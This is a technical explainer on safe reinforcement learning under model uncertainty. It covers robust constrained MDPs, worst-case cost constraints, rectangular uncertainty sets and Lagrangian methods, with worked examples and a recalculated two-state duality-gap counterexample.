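# Safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty: worst-case constraints and dual robustness

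## Constraints, uncertain models and the meaning of worst case

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect, such as a cap on a robot's joint speeds or on the energy a vehicle may use before it reaches a charger. Most agents learn in a simulator because falls during training can damage a real robot and are expensive, but no simulator matches the real machine exactly. Robust reinforcement learning addresses this mismatch by preparing the agent for a range of possible models instead of one. Safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty combines the two approaches, requiring the safety limit to hold even if the training model was wrong.

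A policy can satisfy its constraint in the model it was trained on and violate it when the model changes. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained a constrained agent on ten simulated tasks with a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. On every task the agent learned to do the job and, on average, to keep its cost within the limit. Without retraining the policy, the researchers then changed one physical property of the simulator, for instance the damping of the cart's slider (a kind of friction), the mass of the pole or the length of a limb. The further they moved the property from its training value, the less reward the policy earned and the more it overshot its cost limit. In a comparison over six tasks, under settings the agent had not met in training, the average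 overshoot was 0.18, which is large given that the limits were 0.1 to 0.115 on the cart and walker tasks the paper describes in detail.

### Decision processes with a cost limit

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The table of all these probabilities is the transition kernel P. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to know to give the odds of the next state. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

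R(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) to each step. The agent must maximize R(π, P) while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs, C(π, P), at or below a threshold b that the designer sets. There may be several costs, each with its own threshold. The usual reference is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

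The return and the cost both depend on the kernel P, so an error in P can make both estimates wrong. A return 5% lower than predicted means only that the policy performs worse than expected, but a cost 5% higher than predicted may mean that it violates its constraint.

### From one model to a set of models

The robust MDP replaces the single kernel P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which holds every kernel that the designer considers plausible. The agent looks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable member of the set:

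maximize over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave this problem its modern form in 2005. Researchers often describe an adversary, or "nature", that picks the P that is worst for the agent. The adversary is shorthand for the inner minimization and doesn't imply a real opponent. Solving the inner problem for a fixed policy is called robust policy evaluation. For a cost, the inner problem becomes a maximization because the worst models are those that make the cost high.

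A small example illustrates the inner problem. Suppose the nominal model, the one in the simulator, gives an action a 0.9 probability of leading to a state with remaining cost 0 and a 0.1 probability of leading to one with remaining cost 10. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Now suppose the simulator is wrong one time in ten, with no restriction on what happens then. In the worst case, the action leads to the state with cost 10 whenever the simulator is wrong, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If the threshold is 1.5, the action satisfies the constraint under the nominal model but violates it in the worst case.

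That calculation used a contamination set, in which the nominal model holds with probability 0.9 and anything may happen with probability 0.1. A total-variation set caps how much probability may move from some next states to others. With a cap of 0.1, all of it can come from the harmless state, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 and the worst-case cost is 2. A KL set limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities; a radius of about 0.044 gives the same 0.8 and 0.2. A Wasserstein set limits probability moved times distance moved, so a lot of probability can move to positions a centimetre from where the simulator put the robot, but very little can move to the next room.

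The choice among them can matter a lot for safety, even though these numbers are close. If we add a third next state, a crash with cost 100 to which the simulator gives probability zero, the worst-case cost under 10% contamination rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Under a KL set it does not change, whatever the radius, because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an outcome the nominal model rules out. A KL set can therefore include models that make the simulator's known accidents more likely, but not models that allow accidents the simulator never produces.

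### Why rectangularity makes the problem solvable

A single step is simple, but a policy acts over hundreds of steps, and a kernel lists probabilities for every state and action. An assumption called rectangularity keeps the problem manageable. A set of kernels is (s, a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each state and action, so that the choice at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at any other. It is s-rectangular if the choices are separate across states but may be linked among the actions within a state.

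Under (s, a)-rectangularity the best worst-case value v(s) of starting in state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ] }.

Without the inner minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of its possible successors. The minimum is the small calculation from the last section, done once for each state and action. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess for v, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds cut it a hundredfold. For a cost under a fixed policy, the recursion has the same form, with the cost c in place of r and a maximum in place of the minimum. For many common sets, the inner step takes little computation.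 Under contamination it needs only the nominal average and the worst next state, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several other families for which efficient methods exist.

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), explain why the rectangularity assumption is so useful. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a problem with the same states, and its "action" in each state is to choose the distribution of the next state. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary can make these choices independently in each state, just as an agent can. Robust policy evaluation is then an ordinary MDP, and all the classical algorithms apply.

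Without the product structure, the adversary's choice in one state can restrict its choices in others. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown number p governs the transitions out of two states. The worst value is p = 1 from one state and p = 0 from the other, so no single model is worst for both. Grand-Clément also gives a proof, adapted from earlier work, that evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. In the proof, a single node of a network carries a reward, and the adversary chooses the transitions. The states are tied together by the condition that the probabilities flowing into each node, like those flowing out, add up to one. To keep the agent away from the reward for as long as possible, the adversary would have to lead it once through every other node and back, and deciding whether a network allows such a tour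 is known to be NP-hard.

Rectangular uncertainty sets can be unrealistic. A cart's slider, for example, has the same damping everywhere on the track, so the kernels that come from a range of dampings do not form a rectangular set. To make the set rectangular, the designer has to add kernels in which the damping is high at the left end of the track and low at the right. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption allows any model from the set to apply at each time step. The resulting bound is conservative, since a larger set can only make the worst case worse, and it can be very conservative. With 10% contamination at every step, the probability that the nominal model governs ten steps in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Researchers have therefore looked for milder assumptions, such as r-rectangularity, in which a few independent factors drive the transitions of many states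 together. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that step-by-step evaluation still works for r-rectangular sets.

A slight extension of another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set can matter. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. Two candidate models disagree about which action leads to which state. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

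- If the set contains just the two models, a policy with memory can toss a coin once, see where it lands and then stick with the action that works. Its worst-case return is 4.29.
- If the set also contains every mixture of the two, it includes a model in which each action succeeds half the time. There is then nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.
- If the designer makes the set (s, a)-rectangular, the two actions come apart and both may lead to the bad place. The guaranteed return is 0.

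In all three cases, the designer had the same doubt about which of two models was right. A "worst-case return" therefore means little unless we know what kind of set it refers to.

### Two worst cases in one problem

The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) puts the cost limit and the uncertainty set together. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the framework to work by Russel and colleagues in 2020. Formally:

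maximize over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

subject to: the maximum over P′ in 𝒫 of Cᵢ(π, P′) is at most bᵢ, for every constraint i.

Papers state the same problem with different sign conventions. Ma and colleagues write the constraints as rewards that must stay above a floor, while *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats even the objective as a cost to minimize. Mankowitz and colleagues also study a weaker version, in which only the cost constraint must hold in the worst case and the return is measured in the nominal model alone.

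The prime on P′ matters because the kernel that is worst for the return need not be the kernel that is worst for the cost, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from this. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for distance covered and incurs a cost for skidding. On a slippery floor its policy has return 10 and cost 3, and on a rough floor it has return 6 and cost 1. The worst return is then 6, on the rough floor, while the worst cost is 3, on the slippery floor. If the cost limit is 2, the policy is not acceptable.

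If return and cost are combined into one score, return minus cost, the worst model for that score may not be the worst for the cost. The slippery floor scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the rough floor 6 − 1 = 5, so the rough floor is the worst case for the combined score. Its cost of 1 is well within the limit, so checking only that case misses the violation on the slippery floor. Ganguly and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason why one cannot simply run robust value iteration on a combined value function, and Mankowitz and colleagues keep two separate recursions, with a minimum for the return and a maximum for the cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes the same problem as a misalignment between two adversaries, which causes standard methods based on Lagrange multipliers to fail. Ma and colleagues prove that there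 can also be a duality gap, a difference between the optimum of the constrained problem and that of its Lagrangian dual.

### Safe on average and safe at every step

All the constraints so far limit an expected total. This is called cumulative safety, and it allows individual runs to exceed the limit. The earlier action with a 10% chance of cost 10 has an expected cost of 1, so it exactly meets a limit of 1, even though one run in ten incurs ten times that amount. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) notes that safety, in its sense, is a property of the policy and its parameters. It does not guarantee that a particular trajectory is safe. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% of its cost to the total.

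The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes other ways to define the constraint. A designer can limit the average cost per step, which removes the discounting, or limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, which directly controls how often bad runs occur. The strictest option, stepwise safety, requires the constraint to hold at every state the agent visits. It is the natural choice for preventing collisions and falls, where a good average is not enough.

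Under a stepwise constraint, an agent that checks only whether its current state is safe can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. A car twenty metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the feasible set, the states from which a given policy keeps satisfying it. If disturbances can affect the system, the agent needs a robust invariant set, a set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever under every allowed disturbance.

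Cumulative and stepwise guarantees are hard to compare, and it is a mistake to rank methods by "zero violations" without checking what counted as a violation. A limit on energy use is cumulative, and enforcing it at every step would make no sense, whereas the requirement that a humanoid not fall must hold at every step.

### Uncertain dynamics and uncertain rewards

The designer may also be unsure of the rewards or costs, such as how much wear a hard landing causes. This is easier to handle mathematically than uncertainty about the kernel. For a fixed policy and a known kernel, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state and action. A change in a reward therefore changes the return in proportion. In the running example, if the cost of 10 is really 12, the expected cost rises from 1 to 1.2. Grand-Clément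 shows that, for this reason, robust policy evaluation with uncertain rewards only requires minimizing a linear function over the uncertainty set and doesn't need rectangularity.

An error in the transitions, by contrast, carries over into later steps, because it changes where the agent goes, what it meets there and where it goes next. If a robot has probability p of getting through each step without a fall, it gets through a hundred steps with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is about 90% for p = 0.999 and about 37% for p = 0.99. This difference of less than one percentage point per step, which a simulator could easily get wrong, determines whether the robot is usable.

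### What the guarantee depends on

A worst-case guarantee holds if the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set and the worst case over that set was computed correctly.

A result that Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise addresses the first condition. If a designer builds a set from data that contains the true kernel with probability 95%, the policy with the best worst-case return over the set achieves at least that return in the real system with probability at least 95%. The same holds for a cost limit, since a cost that stays below the threshold for every kernel in the set stays below it for the true kernel whenever the set contains it. But the 95% must apply to the whole kernel at once. If each of 100 state–action pairs has its own 95% confidence region, estimated independently, the chance that all 100 contain the truth is about 0.6%. The designer has to widen every region to compensate,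 and wider regions lower the guaranteed return. If the set comes from engineering judgement instead of data, no such probability is available.

The second condition is usually one of a paper's assumptions. Ganguly and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a policy that meets every constraint, provided it has a robust policy evaluator, which is a routine that returns the worst-case cost of any policy. Such routines exist for small problems with rectangular sets. When neural networks replace tables, the worst-case cost is an estimate, and if the estimate is too low, a policy can pass the check and still exceed the limit.

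Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments did not fully meet either condition. Their uncertainty set consisted of three altered simulators, and they tested on nine or ten settings outside that set. The agent acted only in the nominal simulator and saw the altered ones only through samples of the next state. Training against the worst of the three still reduced the average overshoot from 0.18 to 0.10. The theory does not guarantee zero overshoot when the set contains three simulators and the worst case is a learned estimate.

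## Lagrange multipliers with worst-case dynamics

Mankowitz and colleagues trained their agents with the Lagrangian method, which replaces a limit on cost with a weighted penalty on cost. The method is standard for constrained MDPs, so it was the natural starting point when researchers added an uncertainty set. Between 2020 and 2023 they published four main versions, which differ mostly in how the agent improves its policy once the penalty weight is set.

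### Putting a price on the constraint

The price λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. In a known model P, the agent's combined score is

L(π, λ) = R(π, P) − λ × (C(π, P) − b).

Training starts from some price, often zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on L. The threshold b only adds a constant, so this is an ordinary MDP in which each step earns r − λc.
2. Estimate the cost of the new policy.
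3. If the cost is above b, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below b, lower λ, but never below zero.

Suppose a courier robot can take a short route with return 12 and cost 4 or a long route with return 8 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1. When the multiplier is zero, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 3. If each update changes the multiplier by a tenth of the excess, the multiplier reaches 1.2 after four rounds. The short route is now worth 12 − 1.2 × 4 = 7.2, less than the long route's 8, so the robot switches. The multiplier then falls by 0.1 per round until the short route is worth more again. Over many rounds the robot takes the short route about a quarter of the time, for an average cost of about 1 and an average return of about 9. No mixture of the two routes has a higher return within the limit. But the policy from any single round has a cost of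 either 4 or 0, so it never matches this average.

Researchers call the policy the primal variable and the price the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual method". The dual problem is to find the price at which the best combined score is lowest. Here that price is 1 and the score is 9, the same as the best return within the limit. This equality is called strong duality. It holds for a CMDP whenever some policy stays strictly within every limit, a requirement called Slater's condition. The proof relies on the possible visit frequencies forming a convex set, so for any two policies, a third visits each state and action with the average of their discounted frequencies.

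### Worst-case values in the score

In an RCMDP each term of the score takes its own worst case:

L(π, λ) = min over P of R(π, P) − λ × (max over P′ of C(π, P′) − b).

The update for the multiplier λ carries over easily to worst-case dynamics. Mankowitz and colleagues show that the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is minus the amount by which the worst-case cost exceeds the limit, so λ should rise whenever that cost is above the limit. Computing this update requires only robust policy evaluation.

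Improving the policy is much harder because, as Ganguly and colleagues point out, the mismatch between the two worst cases rules out robust value iteration even with a fixed multiplier. In a robust MDP without constraints, or a constrained MDP without uncertainty, an agent can find the best policy by repeatedly choosing, in each state, the action that looks best under current value estimates. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves the broader negative result that no such greedy scheme solves the combined problem for general uncertainty sets.

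### A worst case that moves with the policy

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, posed the problem and proposed a policy gradient for it. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that improves the score. They built the uncertainty set from data. For each state and action, it contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed one (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most

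ψ = √( (2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ) ),

where n is the number of observed transitions, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the set contains the truth. Such sets can be large. On a grid of 25 cells with four moves, 100 observations of each move and 90% confidence, ψ is about 0.70, which lets the worst case shift 35% of the probability. It takes 10,000 observations of each move to bring that down to 3.5%.

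The derivation of the gradient starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is a product of transition and action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In an ordinary policy gradient, only the action terms depend on θ, so the transition terms drop out. Russel and colleagues drop them too, although their transitions come from the worst-case kernel, which depends on the policy. They also replace the two worst-case kernels with one, arguing that reward and cost in reality arise along the same trajectory. The designer chooses whether that kernel is worst for the return or for the cost.

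Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that the worst-case kernel changes with the policy, so a formula that treats it as fixed does not give the gradient of the robust value and need not improve the policy. How much this matters depends on the policy. Suppose a robot sets its speed x between 0 and 1, with return 4 + 6x on a rough floor and 10 − 6x on a slippery one. Below x = 0.5 the rough floor is worst and the slope is +6; above it the slippery floor is worst and the slope is −6. Treating the worst floor as fixed therefore gives the correct slope everywhere except at 0.5. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimization, the same is true of smooth problems in general: where a single kernel is worst, the gradient under that kernel is correct, even if the worst kernel shifts with the policy. At x = 0.5, however, the slope jumps from +6 to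 −6, and the worst-case return peaks there, at 7. A gradient method with fixed steps will oscillate around that point.

Using the same transition kernel for the objective and the constraint seems to me the more serious problem for safety. The published algorithm uses the kernel that is worst for the main objective and updates the Lagrange multiplier from the constraint cost under that kernel. If another kernel in the uncertainty set gives a higher constraint cost, the multiplier never reflects it.

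Russel and colleagues state that convergence to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy or the multiplier alone is an improvement, follows from standard techniques, but they don't give the proof. Their only experiment compares the returns of a standard, a robust and a robust constrained agent on an inventory problem, in which the agent orders stock to meet random demand. They report no constraint costs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the constraint held.

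### Robust constraints in continuous control

Mankowitz and colleagues, also in 2020, implemented their two separate recursions with two critics, neural networks that estimate the remaining return and the remaining cost. After each action, the return critic learns from the lowest estimate among the next states the simulators produce, and the cost critic from the highest. The learner then combines the two estimates into one score, weighting the cost by the current Lagrange multiplier, and passes it to D4PG or DMPO, two existing algorithms for continuous control, which update the policy as usual.

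The main comparison used six tasks. In the table, the limit applies to the average cost over an episode.

| Task | What the constraint restricts | Limit | Altered property | Training values | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole speed near balance | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0–2.6 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole speed near balance | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025–0.035 |
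| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole speed near balance | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05–0.8 |
| Walker | Joint speed | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148–0.21 |
| Walker | Joint speed | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Quadruped | Joint angle | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85–1.2 |

The first training value is always the nominal one, so only two of the three simulators in each set were altered. For the walker's torso and the quadruped's shin, every test value lies outside the training range, so even a perfect worst-case solution would guarantee nothing at those values.

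The baselines separate the effect of a robust return from the effect of a robust constraint. The "soft" variant, which the researchers ran only with D4PG, uses the average return over the three simulators instead of the lowest. All figures are averages over the test settings.

| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
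| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Return and constraint | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Constraint, with soft return | 723 | 0.12 | – | – |

Making the return alone robust barely improved safety. Making the constraint robust cut the overshoot by nearly 40%, and also making the return robust mainly increased reward. The differences in return under D4PG are small relative to the reported spread (734 ± 78 against 673 ± 93), so I would put more weight on the overshoot.

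The robust agents were safe partly because they were overly cautious. On the walker with altered thighs, their constraint cost in a test setting was far below the limit. Their Lagrange multiplier also stayed above zero after they had met the limit in the nominal simulator, because it responds to the estimated worst-case cost.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that their value estimates converge for a fixed policy and a fixed Lagrange multiplier, but they prove nothing about the policy update. Wang and colleagues therefore group the method with that of Russel and colleagues, as robust evaluation followed by non-robust improvement. The objection is stronger here because the agent collects all its states in the nominal simulator. A state that the robot would reach only on a slippery floor barely affects the update, however bad it is. Danskin's theorem does not justify the update, because the update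 weights states by the nominal kernel instead of the worst-case kernel.

### A convergence proof for the primal-dual method

Wang and colleagues aim to use the true gradient and prove that the method converges. Their constraint requires the worst-case utility to stay above a floor b. The general method allows any (s, a)-rectangular set, and they work it out in full for the contamination set. Each round moves λ according to the worst-case shortfall, then θ along the gradient of the combined score. They add a small pull on λ towards zero, which fades over time and damps the oscillation seen in the courier example.

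The optimal multiplier λ is also at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)) if some policy exceeds the constraint threshold by a margin ζ in its worst case. That policy's combined score is at least λζ, so a large λ makes the best score large. But the dual problem minimizes the best score over λ, and at λ = 0 the best score is at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 1, the upper bound on λ is 200.

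Besides this margin, the proof assumes that the policy depends smoothly on its parameters and that the gradients of the score are Lipschitz, so they cannot change abruptly. Under these assumptions, the method comes within 2ε of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier make no difference, in on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. Ten times more precision may therefore take 10,000 times as many rounds. A stationary point may not be the best policy, or even a safe one. Wang and colleagues prove separately that the policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε if the next update keeps the multiplier below its ceiling. They say the method always returns a feasible policy, but their proposition includes that condition.

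The contamination set breaks the Lipschitz assumption, because its worst case contains a minimum over next states and the gradient jumps when the minimum switches from one state to another. This is the same kink as in the speed example. Wang and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth function of the state values V(i),

ln( Σ exp(σ V(i)) ) / σ, with σ negative.

For two states with values 1 and 2, the smoothed minimum is 0.69 at σ = −1 and almost exactly 1 at σ = −10. If smoothing changes each value function by at most ε, the optimal value of the dual problem changes by at most (1 + Λ)ε, where Λ is the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier. With Λ = 200, this bound is 201ε, so even a small smoothing error could matter.

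They also give a version that learns from samples, which is possible because the agent can estimate the worst case under contamination from nominal samples alone. The proof covers problems small enough to store in a table.

The proof does not assume strong duality. Wang and colleagues expected strong duality to hold, but then constructed a robust MDP whose worst-case visit frequencies do not form a convex set, so the standard proof of strong duality fails. They still solve the dual problem and accept that its solution may be suboptimal for the original problem.

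The experiments used randomly generated MDPs, a frozen lake with holes and a taxi problem, with 20% and 30% contamination. The non-robust primal-dual method violated the worst-case constraint. The new method and a heuristic built in the style of the 2020 papers both satisfied it, but the new method achieved a higher worst-case return. In these experiments, robust evaluation was therefore enough for feasibility, and the better gradient improved the return. The utilities were largely random numbers, so the tests provide little evidence about physical safety.

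### Worst for the return, the cost or the combined score

Russel and colleagues' algorithm uses a single worst-case kernel, which can be either the one with the lowest return or the one with the highest cost. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added a third option, the kernel with the lowest combined score R − λC.

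With this option, the worst-case model depends on the multiplier λ. In the delivery robot example, the policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 3 on a slippery floor, and a return of 6 and a cost of 1 on a rough floor, with a cost limit of 2. The rough floor gives the lower combined score when λ is below 2, and the slippery floor does when λ is above 2. Bossens's algorithm measures the cost under the same worst-case model. If λ starts at 1, the algorithm measures a cost of 1, lowers λ and never evaluates the slippery floor, where the policy exceeds the limit. If λ starts at 3, it detects the violation immediately. Using separate worst cases for return and cost avoids this problem but is more pessimistic, because it pairs the lowest return with the highest cost even when no single model produces both.

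Bossens also changed how training finds the worst case. The original algorithm recomputes it from a ranking of the estimated state values, so one badly underestimated state can suddenly become a likely successor of every state and action. Bossens instead trains a neural network as an adversary that starts from the nominal model and gradually lowers the combined score, with a penalty for leaving the L1 set.

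He compared the variants on inventory management and on two small grids, where entering certain cells incurs a cost. Each score in the table is the return minus 500 times the overshoot, so higher is better.

| Test | Gradual adversary, combined score | Worst for combined score | Worst for return | Worst for cost | Nominal model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, changed demand | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
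| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 1, shifted transitions | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Grid 2, worst-case failures | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

No adversary performed best in every test. The gradual adversary came first or second in each, though it was a distant second in the inventory problem. The kernel that is worst for the cost won on the second grid. Bossens explains this by saying that avoiding costly cells is harder there than reaching the goal. On the first grid, none of the three variants that jump straight to the worst case learned to reach the goal. Two of them satisfied the constraint, but a constrained agent with no robustness scored better than all three. Measuring only overshoot would have hidden the failure to reach the goal, because an agent that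 stays far from both the costly cells and the goal has no overshoot.

### The duality assumption and later methods

Overall, the experiments support evaluating the constraint robustly. Doing so reduced violations in Mankowitz and colleagues' simulators and met the worst-case constraint in Wang and colleagues' small problems, but it ruined task performance in Bossens's first grid. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

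Nobody had proved that a solution of the dual problem also solves the original one. Zhang and colleagues described strong duality for this problem as an open question in 2024, and Ma and colleagues later showed that it can fail. Zhang and colleagues restored strong duality under Slater's condition by enlarging the set of policies. Their agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, and the value of the mixture is the average of the policies' worst-case values. They also give an efficient algorithm for contamination sets, with a proof, and note that none of the earlier Lagrangian methods had a provable policy step for any specific uncertainty set.

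The courier example shows the drawback of this solution. The best mixture takes the short route in one episode out of four, and in those episodes the expected cost is 4, although the limit is 1. That may be acceptable for an energy budget averaged over many trips, but it would be hard to defend if the limit were on collisions.

Much of the 2025 work abandoned the multiplier. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), which limits the long-run average cost per step, gives two reasons: the worst-case visit frequencies need not form a convex set, and the maximization over kernels makes the Lagrangian hard to solve. Ma and colleagues also optimize the policy directly, without a multiplier.

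By contrast, Bossens and Nitanda keep the scheme in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They update both the policy and the adversarial kernel by mirror descent, which penalizes large departures from the current solution. With exact values, the error in the robust Lagrangian shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. When the agent learns from samples, the rate is 1/T^(1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many samples.

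These rates don't settle whether the duality gap is zero. Bossens and Nitanda assume that for every kernel in the set, some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and state that this implies a zero duality gap. That implication is standard for a single known kernel, but with a set of kernels, the assumption does not even ensure that one policy is safe under all of them. For example, if one of two roads is icy, the other is safe, but a driver who has to choose before knowing which one is icy may have no safe choice.

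## A two-state example where the Lagrangian fails

The multiplier methods of the last section solve the dual problem, so they are guaranteed to find the best safe policy only if strong duality holds. It holds for CMDPs, but whether it holds for RCMDPs was an open question until 2025, when Ma and colleagues published a counterexample with two states and two actions that can be checked by hand. Their printed numbers contain an error, but the conclusion still holds after recalculation.

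### Why a single kernel leaves no gap

A CMDP has no duality gap, which is a little surprising. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the return is not a concave function of the policy, and Lagrangian methods often fail on problems that aren't concave. But the return and the cost are both linear if we change variables and describe a policy by its discounted visit frequencies instead of its action probabilities.

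Because these frequencies form a convex set, an agent gains nothing by tossing a coin at the start to choose between policies A and B. In a known kernel, some stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, has the same expected frequencies as the coin toss. If we plot the return of every stationary policy against its cost, the points therefore fill a convex region. Each multiplier sets the slope of a line that touches the edge of this region, and because the region is convex, such lines can reach every point on that edge. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for parametrized ones, if the parametrization is rich enough.

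The weak point under model uncertainty is the third policy, because the stationary policy that reproduces the coin toss depends on the kernel, and in an RCMDP the return and the cost each have their own kernel. Ma and colleagues credit Ghosh with pointing out in 2024 that the standard proof breaks at this step, and Wang and colleagues had already found a robust MDP whose worst-case frequencies do not form a convex set. Neither observation showed that a gap exists, since a theorem can be true even if its usual proof fails.

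Robust MDPs have a different strong duality, which is easy to confuse with Lagrangian duality. For a single reward and a rectangular set, the best worst-case return is the same whether the agent commits to a policy first or the adversary commits to a kernel first. Grand-Clément proves this by applying Sion's minimax theorem to one Bellman step at a time, because the theorem doesn't apply to the return directly. This result exchanges the order of the policy and the kernel, whereas Lagrangian duality requires exchanging the policy and the multiplier.

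### Two states and two worst cases

We can picture the abstract counterexample as a machine that needs servicing. In state s₀ the machine works and earns 1 per step. In state s₁ it is being serviced and earns nothing, and it always returns to work at the next step. While working, it can carry on (action a₀) or ask for service (action a₁). A request fails with probability p, and the designer knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint requires the expected discounted number of services to be at least ρ.

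Let x be the probability that the working machine asks for service. With a discount factor of 0.5,

return = 2 / (1 + x(1 − p)/2),

service = x(1 − p) / (1 + x(1 − p)/2).

For any single p, the return and the service add up to 2, because the machine is always in one of the two states and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Each extra unit of service therefore lowers the return by one unit, so the trade-off is a straight line and there is no gap.

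With p uncertain, the return is lowest when requests succeed often (p = 0.25) and service is lowest when they rarely succeed (p = 0.75). The worst-case return is 16/(8 + 3x) and the worst-case service is 2x/(8 + x). Eliminating x gives the return that a stationary policy can achieve while guaranteeing service v:

return = (2 − v)/(1 + v).

This curve sags below the straight line between its endpoints, so the region now has a dent.

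Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a floor of ρ = 1. No policy can reach this floor, since even a machine that always asks guarantees only 2/9 of a discounted service, about 0.22. Their formula for the optimal policy would give a₁ a probability of 8. They define the gap as the true optimum minus the dual optimum and obtain 21/22, but by weak duality this difference can never be positive. For any multiplier, the best safe policy's combined score is at least as high as its return, so the dual optimum is never below the true one. The journal version of August 2025 and the preprint revised that September both use the same floor.

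The figures below do not appear in the paper. They are recalculated from its model and formulas, with the floor changed to 0.1, which is achievable.

| Probability of asking for service | Worst-case return | Worst-case service | Combined score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

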